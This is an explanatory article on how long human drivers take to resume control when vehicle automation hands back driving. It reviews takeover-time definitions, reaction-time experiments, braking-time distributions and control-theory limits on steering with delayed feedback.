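# Human reaction delays and takeover time when automation hands back control

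## What happens in a handoff and which times are measured

Cars that steer and control their own speed still depend on a person for situations their software cannot handle. When one comes up, control passes from the automation to the driver, which engineers call a handoff or a takeover. The driver needs time to notice the situation, understand it, act and complete the chosen manoeuvre, and the road ahead limits the total time available.

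A car is driving itself at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway while the person behind the wheel reads. The vehicle in front suddenly pulls into the middle lane, revealing a crash that blocks the right-hand lane 233 metres ahead, 7 seconds away at the current speed. A tone sounds and an icon lights up in the instrument cluster. Gold, Damböck and colleagues recreated almost exactly this scene in a BMW driving simulator for their 2013 paper *Take over!*, with a visual task on a screen instead of a book.

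The tone and the icon are the takeover request, the signal that the person should resume control. The driver first stops reading and looks up. (Gold and colleagues timed the first movement of the eyes away from the task separately from the first look at the road.) The driver then puts their hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake pedal. All of this can happen before the driver understands the situation. To understand it, the driver has to see that the lane is blocked, judge how fast the gap is closing, and check the mirror and look over the shoulder to find out whether the middle lane is free. The driver then chooses between braking and steering, and only after that makes the first deliberate input by pressing the pedal or turning the wheel. In the BMW simulator, the automation switched off at that point.

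The steps of a takeover don't always happen strictly one after another. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a pooled analysis of 129 studies, lists perception, processing and decision before the repositioning of hands and feet. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes the intervals as overlapping. It also cites findings that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into place hardly changes from one scenario to the next, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Having hands on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that a driver understands the situation.

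The handoff continues after the driver's first input. The driver still has to carry out the manoeuvre, and may then drive worse than their own average for a while. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) calls this period the control stabilisation phase, and acknowledges that its start is hard to identify because the manoeuvre merges gradually into it.

### Where the clocks start and stop

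Takeover time is the most commonly reported measure. Liang and colleagues, following the standard ISO 21959:2020, define it as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is ready to act, for instance when the hands are back on the wheel, and others until the first deliberate steering or braking. If a driver grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds and brakes after 3, the first group would record a takeover time of 1.5 seconds and the second 3 seconds.

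Liang and colleagues choose the first deliberate input, which is the better measure of what a driver can still do, since gripping the wheel does not slow the car. The usual thresholds for this input are 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle or 10% of brake-pedal travel. They come from Gold and colleagues, who judged from their own drivers' data that smaller steering movements only stabilised the car and that lighter braking produced no noticeable deceleration. The thresholds are therefore a convention based on a few dozen people in one simulator. They are sensible enough, but the steering angle alone does not show whether a 2-degree movement was a decision or a startled jerk.

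Official definitions are mostly similar. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a two-part technical report, uses a "significant driver intervention" to mark when the driver resumes control. *Takeover time* (2025), an entry in the online taxonomy of the European project FAME, measures from the request to a "significant intentional intervention". Sources differ on whether pressing a button counts. ISO and FAME both accept using a switch to turn the automation off as an intervention, and Zhang and colleagues included studies that timed a button press, but Liang and colleagues classify pressing a manual-driving button as only a sign of readiness. A driver can press such a button before starting to work out where to steer.

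When there is no takeover request, Zhang and colleagues measure takeover time from the critical event, such as an obstacle coming into view. They excluded studies in which the event and the request came at different moments, because it was impossible to tell which one the drivers had responded to. In one such experiment, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request.

The time budget is what the situation allows: the time from the request, or from the critical event, until the automation reaches its limit or the car hits something. In the motorway example it is 7 seconds. The usual calculation assumes that the car keeps its speed and its lane. If the automation begins to slow the car as it issues the request, the driver has longer than the nominal figure. (Anyone going back to the older papers should know that Gold and colleagues, in their abstract, use "take-over time" for the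 time budget. Their two "take-over times" of 5 and 7 seconds are how much warning people got.)

What remains of the budget once the person has taken over is the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

If a driver has a time budget of 7 seconds and first brakes 3 seconds after the request, a buffer of 4 seconds remains for the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues called this "remaining action time". Liang and colleagues use "buffer" only for a margin that an engineer adds in advance to a prediction of how long the driver will take. The subtraction is the same, but it uses the predicted time instead of the driver's actual time.

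### What the driver is supposed to be doing

Whether the driver gets a takeover request depends on the kind of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the commonly used scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At two of these levels, the car handles both steering and speed, but a person must be ready to step in.

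With partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout, spot whatever the system misses, and take over at once when necessary. ISO gives the example of a car in roadworks that follows invalid lane markings without sounding a tone, so the driver has to see the error and override the steering. ISO notes in the second part of its report that even when a Level 2 system issues a takeover request, it may switch off immediately afterwards.

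With conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all the driving and watches the road under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may look away but must take over when asked. SAE International calls the state this requires receptivity, and distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a ringing telephone without having watched it. A Level 3 system normally keeps driving for a time after the request. If nobody responds, it may then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a stop or other fallback that the automation carries out, though SAE International does not expect every Level 3 system to be capable of one.

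These are descriptions of duties. SAE International says that a "role" is what the design expects of a person, and that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. It also expects a Level 3 system to issue its request early enough for the person to respond appropriately, but the definition of the level doesn't specify how many seconds that is, so the number has to come from measurements of people.

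Both kinds of handoff, with and without a warning tone, remain relevant in new cars. BMW has left its Level 3 system out of the facelifted 7 Series for lack of demand but continues to develop it (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Volkswagen has begun testing Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Meanwhile, Level 2 systems are doing more of the driving. A new Mercedes system can drive through a city from starting point to destination, but the driver must still pay attention, keep hands on the wheel and take over whenever the system needs it (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*).

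### Brake, swerve or do nothing

In the blocked-lane example, the driver may brake, swerve into the middle lane or do nothing, and the pedals and the wheel will work for the full 7 seconds. Which of these three actions can the driver still take after 1, 3 or 6 seconds?

Some school physics gives a first answer. Stopping from speed *v* within a distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. Moving sideways by one lane width *w* within a time *t*, and ending up straight again, takes a sideways acceleration of at least 4*w*/*t*², half the time in one direction and half in the other. With a lane 3.5 metres wide, and a car that holds 120 km/h until the manoeuvre begins, the demands grow like this:

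| Manoeuvre begins | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop short | Sideways acceleration needed to change lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s after the request | 200 m | 2.8 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| 3 s | 133 m | 4.2 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
| 6 s | 33 m | 16.7 m/s² | 14 m/s² |

Tyres on a dry road can provide at most about 10 m/s² of acceleration, so by the sixth second after the request neither a full stop nor a complete lane change is physically possible. Drivers seldom use all of the available grip, so they have to act sooner. Peak accelerations in Gold and colleagues' experiment averaged 5.7 m/s² among drivers with 7 seconds' warning and 6.8 m/s² among those with 5, with a wide spread in both groups. If a driver could hold accelerations of that size steadily, the last moment to begin a full stop would be 4.1 to 4.6 seconds after the request, and to begin a lane change, 5.4 to 5.6 seconds. These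 estimates are generous because they assume that the brakes and steering take effect instantly.

At this speed, then, swerving takes longer than stopping. Stopping time increases with speed, whereas the time needed to move one lane across does not depend on it, so on these figures stopping becomes the slower of the two somewhere between 64 and 70 km/h. Swerving also requires the driver to know more. A driver can brake hard knowing little more than that something is in the way, although this may endanger a car close behind. To swerve safely, the driver has to know that the middle lane is empty. In the simulator only a minority looked over their shoulder, and Gold and colleagues concluded that a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups.

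Doing nothing never expires. What it leads to depends on the car: perhaps a minimal risk manoeuvre, perhaps a collision at 120 km/h.

A nominal option is an action that the controls and rules allow, whether or not the person can carry it out in time. An exercisable option is a nominal option that this person, in this state, can carry out before it expires. For example, two drivers might both have just looked up from the page one second after the tone. One will be ready to brake after 3.1 seconds, the average for first braking in the seven-second group, and the other will need 5 seconds. A full stop is exercisable for the quicker driver but already only nominal for the slower one, even though the two may look the same. The slower driver may still be able to change lanes if the 5 seconds included a check of the middle lane.

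The buffer assumes unchanged speed, so it cannot be compared directly with the time a stop takes. The quicker driver has a buffer of 3.9 seconds and can still stop in time at 5.7 m/s², even though the stop lasts 5.9 seconds. This is possible because the car takes longer to cover the remaining distance as it slows. The stop needs about 98 metres, and 130 are left.

Options also tend to get worse before they disappear. A driver who brakes after 6 seconds, at the accelerations from the simulator, hits the obstacle at 92 to 97 km/h instead of 120. The driver can still brake, but too late to avoid the crash, so anyone counting a person's options has to specify whether they mean being able to brake or being able to stop in time. Designers of automated assistants meant to preserve people's control over events face the same choice, including when they use formal measures such as empowerment, which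 is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can convey to its later observations.

Published figures for human delay differ partly because they time different parts of this sequence. A laboratory reaction test typically runs from a signal the person is waiting for to a key press, so it leaves out putting down the book, finding the pedal and most of the deciding. Control theorists estimate a delay from continuous steering or tracking, which has no single starting signal. Takeover experiments in simulators usually time from the request to the 2-degree or 10% threshold, while studies of driving quality examine what happens after it. Times recorded in cars on the road depend on what each manufacturer logs as the start and end. Liang and colleagues find an average of 1.14 seconds in reports from four manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds across published studies.

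## Laboratory experiments on the fastest human reactions

The shortest recorded human delays come from simple reaction-time tests, in which a person responds to one known signal with one known movement. An alert adult takes a little over 0.2 seconds. The exact figure is hard to measure because the equipment adds its own delays.

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) measured those delays and subtracted them. They tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in New Zealand. Each person rested an index finger on a mouse button and pressed it as soon as a black-and-white bull's eye appeared on the left or right of a screen. They pressed the same button for either side, so they didn't have to choose a response. The time between bull's eyes varied at random from 1 to 1.8 seconds to stop people from pressing in rhythm. Each person did 20 practice trials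 and then 120 test trials, and the average reaction time in the test trials was 231 milliseconds (ms).

A light sensor showed that the monitor displayed the image 11 ms late. The researchers then took the mouse apart, closed its switch with a relay and found that the computer registered a press 6.8 ms late. Subtracting these delays, 17.8 ms in total, gives an average reaction time of 213 ms. A second experiment, on 189 Californians aged 18 to 82, gave an average of 220 ms after the same correction. Less careful set-ups can add as much as 100 ms, which may partly explain why the averages in other large computer-based studies range from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms.

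Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who first collected such measurements on a large scale, recorded 181 to 189 ms. Some psychologists have concluded from this that people have since become slower and less intelligent. Woods and colleagues disagree, because Galton's notebooks suggest that he kept only the best of three attempts. If a person's attempts vary by about 50 ms, the best of three will be about 35 to 43 ms faster than that person's average. With this difference added, Galton's subjects would have averaged roughly 216 to 232 ms, no faster than the New Zealanders.

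The 0.2 seconds is spent detecting the signal and then moving the finger. Woods and colleagues subtracted the time each person needed to press a button in a fast finger-tapping test, which left 131 ms for detection, or 120 ms without the monitor's delay. Electrical responses to an image appear in the visual cortex about that long after the image appears. The other 100 ms or so is movement. The subtraction assumes that a press takes equally long in both tests, which is plausible but not certain. These stages put a hard limit on how fast anyone can react, and the researchers discarded any press within 110 ms of the signal as a guess.

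Age makes little difference to reactions this fast. Reactions slowed by 0.55 ms per year, so forty years add 22 ms, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 70 centimetres. Detection time did not change with age, so the slowing was in the movement. Readiness made a larger difference than forty years of ageing, as people reacted 28 ms faster after the longest gap between signals than after the shortest.

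### Choosing between responses

Reactions take longer when the person has to work out which response to make. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Edmund Hick and Ray Hyman found a regular pattern in how much longer. Hick arranged ten lamps in a circle, gave his subject a telegraph key for each finger, and lit a lamp at random every five seconds. The result is now called the Hick-Hyman law:

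RT = a + b log₂(n)

RT is the reaction time, *n* the number of equally likely alternatives, *a* the part of the delay common to all reactions, and *b* the time added by each bit of information, that is, by each doubling of the alternatives. Koppa, in *Human Factors*, a chapter of the Federal Highway Administration's *Revised Monograph on Traffic Flow Theory*, puts *b* at around 0.13 seconds for many tasks. Koppa gives no value for *a*. With a single alternative, however, the logarithm is zero and *a* is just the simple reaction time, so the 0.213 seconds from New Zealand can stand in for it:

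| Alternatives | Bits | Reaction time | Distance travelled at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.21 s | 7 m |
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 s | 11 m |
| 4 | 2 | 0.47 s | 16 m |
| 8 | 3 | 0.60 s | 20 m |

Since the two coefficients come from different tasks, the steps between rows are more reliable than the totals.

If some signals are more likely than others, the average information per signal replaces the logarithm: H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each signal. With two signals, one of which appears 90% of the time, H is 0.47 bits and the average time spent choosing falls from 0.13 to 0.06 seconds. People still respond more slowly to the rare signal than to the common one, which is a problem for safety because emergencies are rare.

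Practice reduces the extra reaction time that comes with more choices, and so does a natural pairing of signal and response. People slow down little or not at all as the number of possibilities grows when they name familiar things aloud or move their eyes to a target. Drivers have such pairings too. In *Driver Reaction Time*, an online summary of research, Green describes the strong tendency to steer away from a threat, which takes almost no thought. This can be a mistake, because a driver who sees a car coming from the right tends to steer left, where that car is heading.

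By this formula, choosing between braking, swerving and doing nothing in the blocked-lane example would take log₂(3) × 0.13, or about 0.2 seconds, a small fraction of the 7-second time budget. But the law applies to people who already know which signal calls for which response. The driver in the example must first look over their shoulder to find out whether the middle lane is free, and the law doesn't include the time this takes.

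### One choice at a time

People respond more slowly to a second signal when it arrives while they are still dealing with the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. In a review of the experiments, *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, Pashler (1994) attributes the delay to a "stubborn bottleneck" in choosing actions. A person can take in a second signal while choosing a response to the first, but can't choose a response to the second until the first choice is complete.

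Suppose, for illustration, that recognising a signal takes 100 ms and choosing a response takes 150 ms. If two signals arrive together, the person has recognised both after 100 ms but is busy choosing the first response until 250 ms, so the second response is delayed by 150 ms. If the second signal arrives 100 ms after the first, the delay is only 50 ms, and if it arrives 150 ms or more after the first, there is no delay.

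Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central interference in driving*, tested whether the same delay affects braking, which most drivers have practised for years. Forty students followed a car in a simulator and had to brake as soon as its brake lights came on. Occasionally they also had to report whether a light had flashed, or a tone had sounded, once or twice, either by pressing a key on the steering wheel or by saying "one" or "two". According to *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), a press release on the experiment, they braked 174 ms later when the two tasks coincided than when 350 ms separated them. A car at 120 km/h travels nearly 6 metres in that time. Using tones and spoken answers instead of flashes and key presses did not reduce the delay, even though it left the students' hands free and their eyes on the road.

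The counting task was trivial, and in laboratory experiments this kind of interference usually fades once the signals are 350 to 500 ms apart. It therefore cannot explain delays of several seconds, but it does affect manoeuvres made of several quick inputs. In Green's example, a driver steers left and then right, and the second movement comes more slowly because it follows so closely on the first. Changing lanes to avoid an obstacle requires both movements.

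### Braking in ordinary driving

Braking takes longer than pressing a mouse button, partly because the driver has to move a foot between pedals. That movement accounts for only a small part of the difference, as Koppa cites measurements of 0.15 to 0.17 seconds for pedals 10 to 15 centimetres apart. Whether the driver expects to brake has a larger effect.

Johansson and Rumar (1971), in *Drivers' brake reaction times*, estimated how fast drivers brake when completely surprised. They did this indirectly because it is difficult to surprise a driver more than once. They stopped 321 drivers on the open road and told them that a horn would sound somewhere in the next 10 kilometres as a signal to brake. They then tested five people repeatedly, with and without this warning, and multiplied the 321 drivers' times by the ratio between the two conditions. The corrected median was 0.9 seconds. They estimated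 that a quarter of drivers would take longer than 1.2 seconds, and that a few times would exceed 2 seconds.

The estimated size of the surprise effect therefore comes from five people. The method also multiplies every driver's reaction time by the same factor, although surprise may slow some people far more than others.

Marc Green reviewed the later literature in 2000 and arrived at three typical braking times, which his online summary breaks down into parts. A driver who expects to brake needs about 0.7 seconds, with 0.5 to perceive and decide and 0.2 to move the foot. The time is 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as a pedestrian stepping out from the side. Most studies stop timing when the foot touches the pedal, and Green allows about 0.3 seconds more for the pedal to go down and the brakes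 to engage.

In a reply published the same year, Summala objected that such values ignore urgency. Drivers can brake within a second of a highly unexpected event if a collision is close enough. Green has since accepted much of this argument, and his summary now opens with a warning that a standard reaction time "cannot and does not exist". He adds that urgency can also make reactions very long if the only escape is to steer into the oncoming lane, because the driver has to weigh one danger against another.

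Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, analyzed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grew on the driver's retina, relative to the image's size. At a steady closing speed, this rate is roughly one divided by the time left before a collision, so a rate of 0.2 per second means about five seconds remain.

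That value was close to a threshold. In 142 of the events they analysed, the image was already growing at least that fast when the driver looked back at the road. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average. In another 122 events, the driver was watching the road as the threat developed. Of these drivers, 80 braked within a second after the rate reached 0.2, 20 braked before it did, and 22 took longer than a second. The brake lights of the vehicle ahead explained much less of when drivers braked. When the lights came on in the driver's view, the driver braked more than a second later in most cases, and sometimes five or six seconds later.

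Markkula and colleagues suggest that the brain accumulates noisy evidence of a threat and triggers braking once the total is high enough. Evidence builds faster when the image of the threat grows quickly, so drivers react faster in urgent situations. Expectation also matters, because other cues can add to the evidence or cancel it. If so, Green and Summala were both right, and a reaction time measured from when the brake lights come on would mostly reflect how quickly the situation becomes dangerous. In simulator studies of one basic scenario, average reaction times ranged from 1 to 3 seconds, depending on how urgent the researchers had made it.

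The data may leave out drivers who braked early and gently, because they never had a near-crash. Markkula and colleagues answer that a model built from the recordings accounted for 73% of the variation in average reaction times across four simulator studies, which did not select drivers in this way. That is a good answer for drivers who were looking at the road, but the analysis leaves out 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of collision or closest approach. The 0.42 seconds is also measured only from when the driver's eyes return to the road, so it excludes the time spent looking elsewhere.

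When the obstacle blocking the lane appears 7 seconds ahead, its image grows at about 0.14 per second, and the rate does not reach the 0.2 threshold until two seconds later. A driver who relied on this cue alone might lose those two seconds even while watching the road, which is a good argument for a warning tone.

### Why averages hide the slow drivers

Reaction times are skewed to the right, with most values near the fast end and a long tail of slow ones. This is because drivers need some minimum time to perceive something before they can brake, but a glance at the mirror, confusion or a wandering mind can delay braking by almost any amount.

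Koppa describes this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow the usual bell curve. Fitted to the results of sixteen studies of braking, it gives these values:

| | Driver expects to brake | Driver is surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 s | 1.31 s |
| Median | 0.53 s | 1.18 s |
| 85th percentile | 0.64 s | 1.87 s |
| 95th percentile | 0.72 s | 2.45 s |
| 99th percentile | 0.82 s | 3.31 s |

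Each percentile equals the median multiplied by *e*^(*sz*). Here *s* is the spread of the logarithms (0.18 for expected braking and 0.44 for surprise), and *z* is the percentile's position on a standard bell curve (1.65 for the 95th). Surprise roughly doubles the median and quadruples the 99th percentile.

If an engineer relies on the mean of 1.31 seconds and allows surprised drivers 2 seconds to start braking, about 12% of them will be too late, according to Koppa's lognormal curve. The same curve has one driver in 100 taking longer than 3.31 seconds. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would be badly misleading at the extremes, because it would have only about one driver in 1,900 taking that long and would give 1.6% of drivers a negative reaction time. The 99th percentile is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and the sixteen studies used different methods, so the second decimal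 place means little.

Other estimates of the slowest reaction times are shorter. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which combines four braking studies, reports a mean reaction time of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object and a 95th percentile of 2.0 seconds.

American road designers allow 2.5 seconds for drivers to react, a value meant to cover most drivers under most conditions, according to the National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024). Trafitec's *Nordic Human Factors Guidelines Reaktionstid* (2023), a Danish review, traces the official justification to Johansson and Rumar's 1971 experiment, where 2.5 seconds was supposedly the 85th to 90th percentile for surprised drivers. The experiment's published figures don't support this. If the corrected times are lognormal, a median of 0.9 seconds and an upper quartile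 of 1.2 put the 90th percentile near 1.6 seconds. The allowance still looks sensible, since it is just above Koppa's 95th percentile for surprise.

Average reaction times leave out people who never react. In one experiment that Koppa describes, a barrier sprang up from a slot in a test track in front of 26 drivers. The mean of 0.82 seconds covers only the 22 who braked. In another, a barrel rolled off a parked pickup beside an open road, and one of the twelve drivers seemed not to notice it. Even the New Zealanders, whose only task for four minutes was to press a button, made no valid press for about 3% of the signals.

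### How ready the participants were

Nearly all of these people were more prepared to react than a driver reading a book would be. The New Zealanders had a finger on the button and knew what was coming. The students in the simulator had been told to brake when they saw brake lights. Even the surprised drivers were driving, with their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals, and they knew their speed and roughly what nearby traffic was doing. In *Reaction Time of Drivers to Road Stimuli*, Triggs and Harris (1982) complained that most studies used people the researchers had already briefed.

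Some experiments leave out the slow part of a reaction, when the obstacle is visible but the driver has not yet noticed it. According to Green's website, Visual Expert, Olson and Sivak (1986) had each driver return to the scene and point out where they had first seen the obstacle. Timing therefore started when the driver noticed the obstacle, rather than when it became visible.

The measurements are still useful as a lower limit. If braking would have to begin within half a second of the first sign of danger, practically no driver, however attentive, could do it in time, and no further experiment is needed to rule it out. A longer window is not enough for every driver. Most drivers who are already watching the road can act within 2 seconds, but someone who is reading needs longer. The extra time depends on what the person was doing and how complicated the road is, so researchers have to measure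 it on people who have actually handed driving over to the automation, rather than add a fixed allowance to the laboratory figure.

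## Control theory of people acting on delayed feedback

A reaction test ends when the person first presses a button or pedal, but a driver has to keep steering. Each correction responds to something the driver saw a fraction of a second earlier. If the correction comes too late, the car has already begun to swing the other way, and the correction makes the error larger. Control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct their own errors, gives the delay at which this happens.

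Engineers began to describe people this way during the Second World War, when Arnold Tustin measured how gunners aimed a power-driven gun. McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974) sets out the theory that grew from this work. In its standard experiment, the tracking task, a person watches a line on a screen drift away from a fixed mark and moves a stick to bring it back. The drift looks random, so the person cannot anticipate it, and the screen shows only the error, the gap between the line and the mark.

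### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel describe the person and the machine together with one formula, the crossover model:

Yp(jω)Yc(jω) = ωc e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Yp stands for the person (*p* for pilot) and Yc for the machine. Each is a transfer function, which gives the change in size and the delay between input and output for a sine wave of any frequency ω. The two are multiplied because the person's hand movement is the machine's input. Frequencies are in radians per second, and 2π (about 6.3) radians per second is one cycle per second. j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing.

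The right-hand side has three parts:

| Part | Effect on the size of the wave | Effect on its timing |
|---|---|---|
| ωc | multiplies it by ωc | none |
| 1/(jω) | divides it by ω | a quarter of a cycle later |
| e^(−jωτ) | none | τ seconds later |

A wave at the crossover frequency ωc comes out the same size as it went in. Below that frequency, corrections cancel most of the error, and far above it they have almost no effect. The crossover frequency is therefore roughly the highest frequency of disturbance that the person and machine together can still correct. The other number, τ, is the effective time delay, a single delay that stands for all the lags between what the person sees and the movement they make in response. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) includes both pure transmission delays and the fast lags of nerves and muscles in τ.

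The formula can also be explained without sine waves. The line moves back towards the mark at a speed equal to ωc times the error the person saw τ seconds earlier. If ωc is 5 per second, an error of 1 centimetre makes the line move back at 5 centimetres per second after a delay of τ seconds.

Only the product of Yp and Yc has this form. When the machine changes, practised people adjust their behaviour to keep the product nearly the same. McRuer and Krendel demonstrated this with a flying instructor who held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. They recorded the error and the stick for several simulated machines, then slid one trace along the other until the two matched. The distance they slid it was the effective delay.

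| What the stick controls | What the pilot responded to | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| The line's speed | The error | 0.14 s |
| The line's acceleration | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |
| The speed of a line that also runs away by itself | The error | 0.07 s |

Driving has rough equivalents of these rows. At low and moderate speeds, the steering wheel sets how fast the car's heading changes, as in the first row. When the driver can see little of the road ahead, the car's sideways position in the lane behaves more like the second row. A car that tends to oversteer becomes unstable above a certain speed, as in the third row.

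These delays come from one person, and McRuer and Krendel matched the traces by eye. They also reproduce model fits to a larger set of measurements, which give delays of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.13 seconds for the same three kinds of machine. The 0.07 seconds is probably too short, but both sets of figures show that acceleration control has by far the longest delay. Most of the delays are shorter than the 0.213 seconds of a simple reaction test, probably because someone who is already tracking does not have to notice a signal and start moving from rest.

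Acceleration control is slower because the person has to anticipate. If the stick sets acceleration and the person pushes it in proportion to the error, the line is still moving fast when it reaches the mark, and it overshoots. To prevent this, the person has to start slowing the line before it arrives, which means judging its speed as well as its position. Control engineers call this generating lead. Allen and Jex write in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission* that it takes extra mental processing. In the instructor's case it added 0.29 seconds. McRuer and Krendel estimate that responding to the error's acceleration as well would add more than half a second. They also list drawbacks besides the delay, including stress and less capacity to cope with the unexpected.

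### How much delay the loop can bear

The stability limit follows from the timing column of the first table. A correction opposes the error the person saw. If it arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign and the correction adds to it. The 1/(jω) factor already adds a quarter cycle of lag, which leaves a quarter cycle for the delay.

A full cycle lasts 2π/ω seconds, so the delay uses up its quarter at the frequency where τ = π/(2ω), or ω = π/(2τ). At that frequency, each wave of error comes back as a push in the wrong direction, ωc/ω times its original size. If that ratio is less than 1, the swings die out. If it is more than 1, they grow. Stable control therefore requires ωc to be below π/(2τ), which is the same as

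τωc < π/2

With the instructor's delay of 0.14 seconds, the limit is π/0.28, or 11.2 radians per second (1.8 cycles per second). If the machine adds 0.2 seconds, the total delay is 0.34 seconds and the limit falls to 4.6 radians per second (0.7 cycles per second). Each swing at the limit lasts four times the delay, so its duration increases from 0.56 to 1.36 seconds.

People keep their crossover frequency well below the limit, because a loop close to it keeps oscillating for a long time after every disturbance. In the larger set of measurements, people controlling the line's speed had a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second, 54% of the limit for their delay of 0.18 seconds. For acceleration control it was 3.25 radians per second, or 68% of the limit. An extra 0.2 seconds of delay would lower the limit for speed control to 4.1 radians per second, so people with a crossover frequency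 of 4.75 would have to respond more gently or lose control.

Responding more gently leaves larger errors. For slow disturbances, McRuer and Krendel give a simple rule:

(typical error / typical disturbance)² = ⅓ (ωi/ωc)²

Here ωi is the highest frequency in the disturbance, and "typical" means the root mean square. If the disturbance goes up to 1 radian per second and ωc is 4.75, the typical error is 12% of the disturbance. If the delay grew by 0.2 seconds, the person would have to reduce ωc to about 2.25 to keep the same safety margin, and the typical error would rise to about a quarter of the disturbance.

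Delays of this size occur when people drive or operate machines remotely. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), people steered a one-tenth-scale car over a wireless network that took about 100 ms to send their commands and 300 ms to return information. Adding these 0.4 seconds to the instructor's 0.14 seconds would lower the limit to 2.9 radians per second. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) calculates the total delay in operating a robot remotely by adding the time needed to send the command, filter and process it, move the robot and return the video. Faster computation therefore helps little if most of the delay comes from the robot's movement or the camera.

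*ExtremControl* (2026) measured how delay affected people who operated a humanoid robot through their own body movements. As the total machine delay rose from about 50 to 200 ms, the share of ping-pong balls they returned fell from 80% to 20%, and the time they could keep a ball balanced fell from 7.3 to 1.5 seconds.

Performance can decline much more suddenly when the controller does not adapt. In 180 simulated drives, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that lane keeping held up until the camera delay reached 150 ms and had collapsed by 225 ms. An automatic controller was steering, so these thresholds don't apply directly to people, who can respond more gently as the delay grows.

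### Unstable systems and the critical tracking task

Some systems run away if nobody corrects them. In the simplest case the error *x* grows in proportion to its own size, dx/dt = λx, and doubles every 0.69/λ seconds. A person who corrects in proportion to the error seen τ seconds ago changes this to

dx/dt = λx(t) − Kx(t − τ)

where K is the strength of the correction. K must be larger than λ, or the correction will be too weak to stop the drift. If K is too large, however, the late corrections cause growing swings. On the border between shrinking and growing swings, *x* is a steady sine wave. Putting such a wave into the equation gives two conditions:

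K cos ωτ = λ and K sin ωτ = ω

Dividing the second by the first gives tan ωτ = ω/λ, which can be rearranged as

(tan ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(λτ)

For angles between zero and a quarter-turn, the tangent is always larger than the angle in radians, so the left side is more than 1 and λτ must be less than 1. When λτ is 0.5, any K between λ and 2.5λ will keep the system stable. When λτ is 0.9, K must lie between λ and 1.17λ. When λτ reaches 1, the range disappears, and no strength of proportional correction works, however attentive the person is.

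With a delay of 0.14 seconds, a person could in theory stabilize a system with λ up to 7.1 per second, a rate at which errors double every tenth of a second. Adding 0.2 seconds of machine delay lowers the limit to 2.9 per second.

The critical tracking task tests this limit directly. In the version that Allen and Jex describe, the person uses a force-sensitive stick to hold a glowing line at a mark while a computer steadily raises λ. The person's own tremor is enough to set the line moving, so the task needs no outside disturbance. The score is the value of λ when the line finally runs off the screen, which is roughly one divided by the person's effective delay. A trial takes about a minute. A harder version also requires lead, and people lose control of it at a lower λ.

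Allen and Jex gave both versions to four men who spent 90 days sealed in a space station simulator. The men had first trained in about thirty one-hour sessions. Their scores varied by only about 7% around the average. The correlation between the score and the inverse of the delay, which was measured separately in steady tracking, was 0.86. This figure seems to pool the easy and hard versions, which would raise the correlation because the two differ in both score and delay. All four men's scores dipped slightly in the ninth week, when their mood and reported sleep also declined.

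In *Control of Unstable Systems*, Allen, Hogue and Parseghian collected results from three decades of such experiments. They express the limits as a time constant, 1/λ, which in theory must be longer than the delay. Inexperienced people can handle time constants above 0.5 seconds, and well-practised people can handle them down to about 0.3 seconds. The best anyone manages is about 0.2 seconds with a car's steering wheel and 0.15 with a stiff aircraft stick. The aircraft stick figure fits an effective delay of 0.13 or 0.14 seconds well. The limit for inexperienced people is more than three times as long, so the formula is a poor guide to what an ordinary driver can control.

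Allen and colleagues give the example of a car whose rear wheels lock under braking, which can happen without antilock brakes. The locked wheels no longer resist sideways movement, so the car starts to spin. For a typical front-wheel-drive car at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), they calculate a time constant of 0.27 seconds, too short for even most practised people to control. If the driver keeps steering as before, the model is unstable however strongly the driver corrects.

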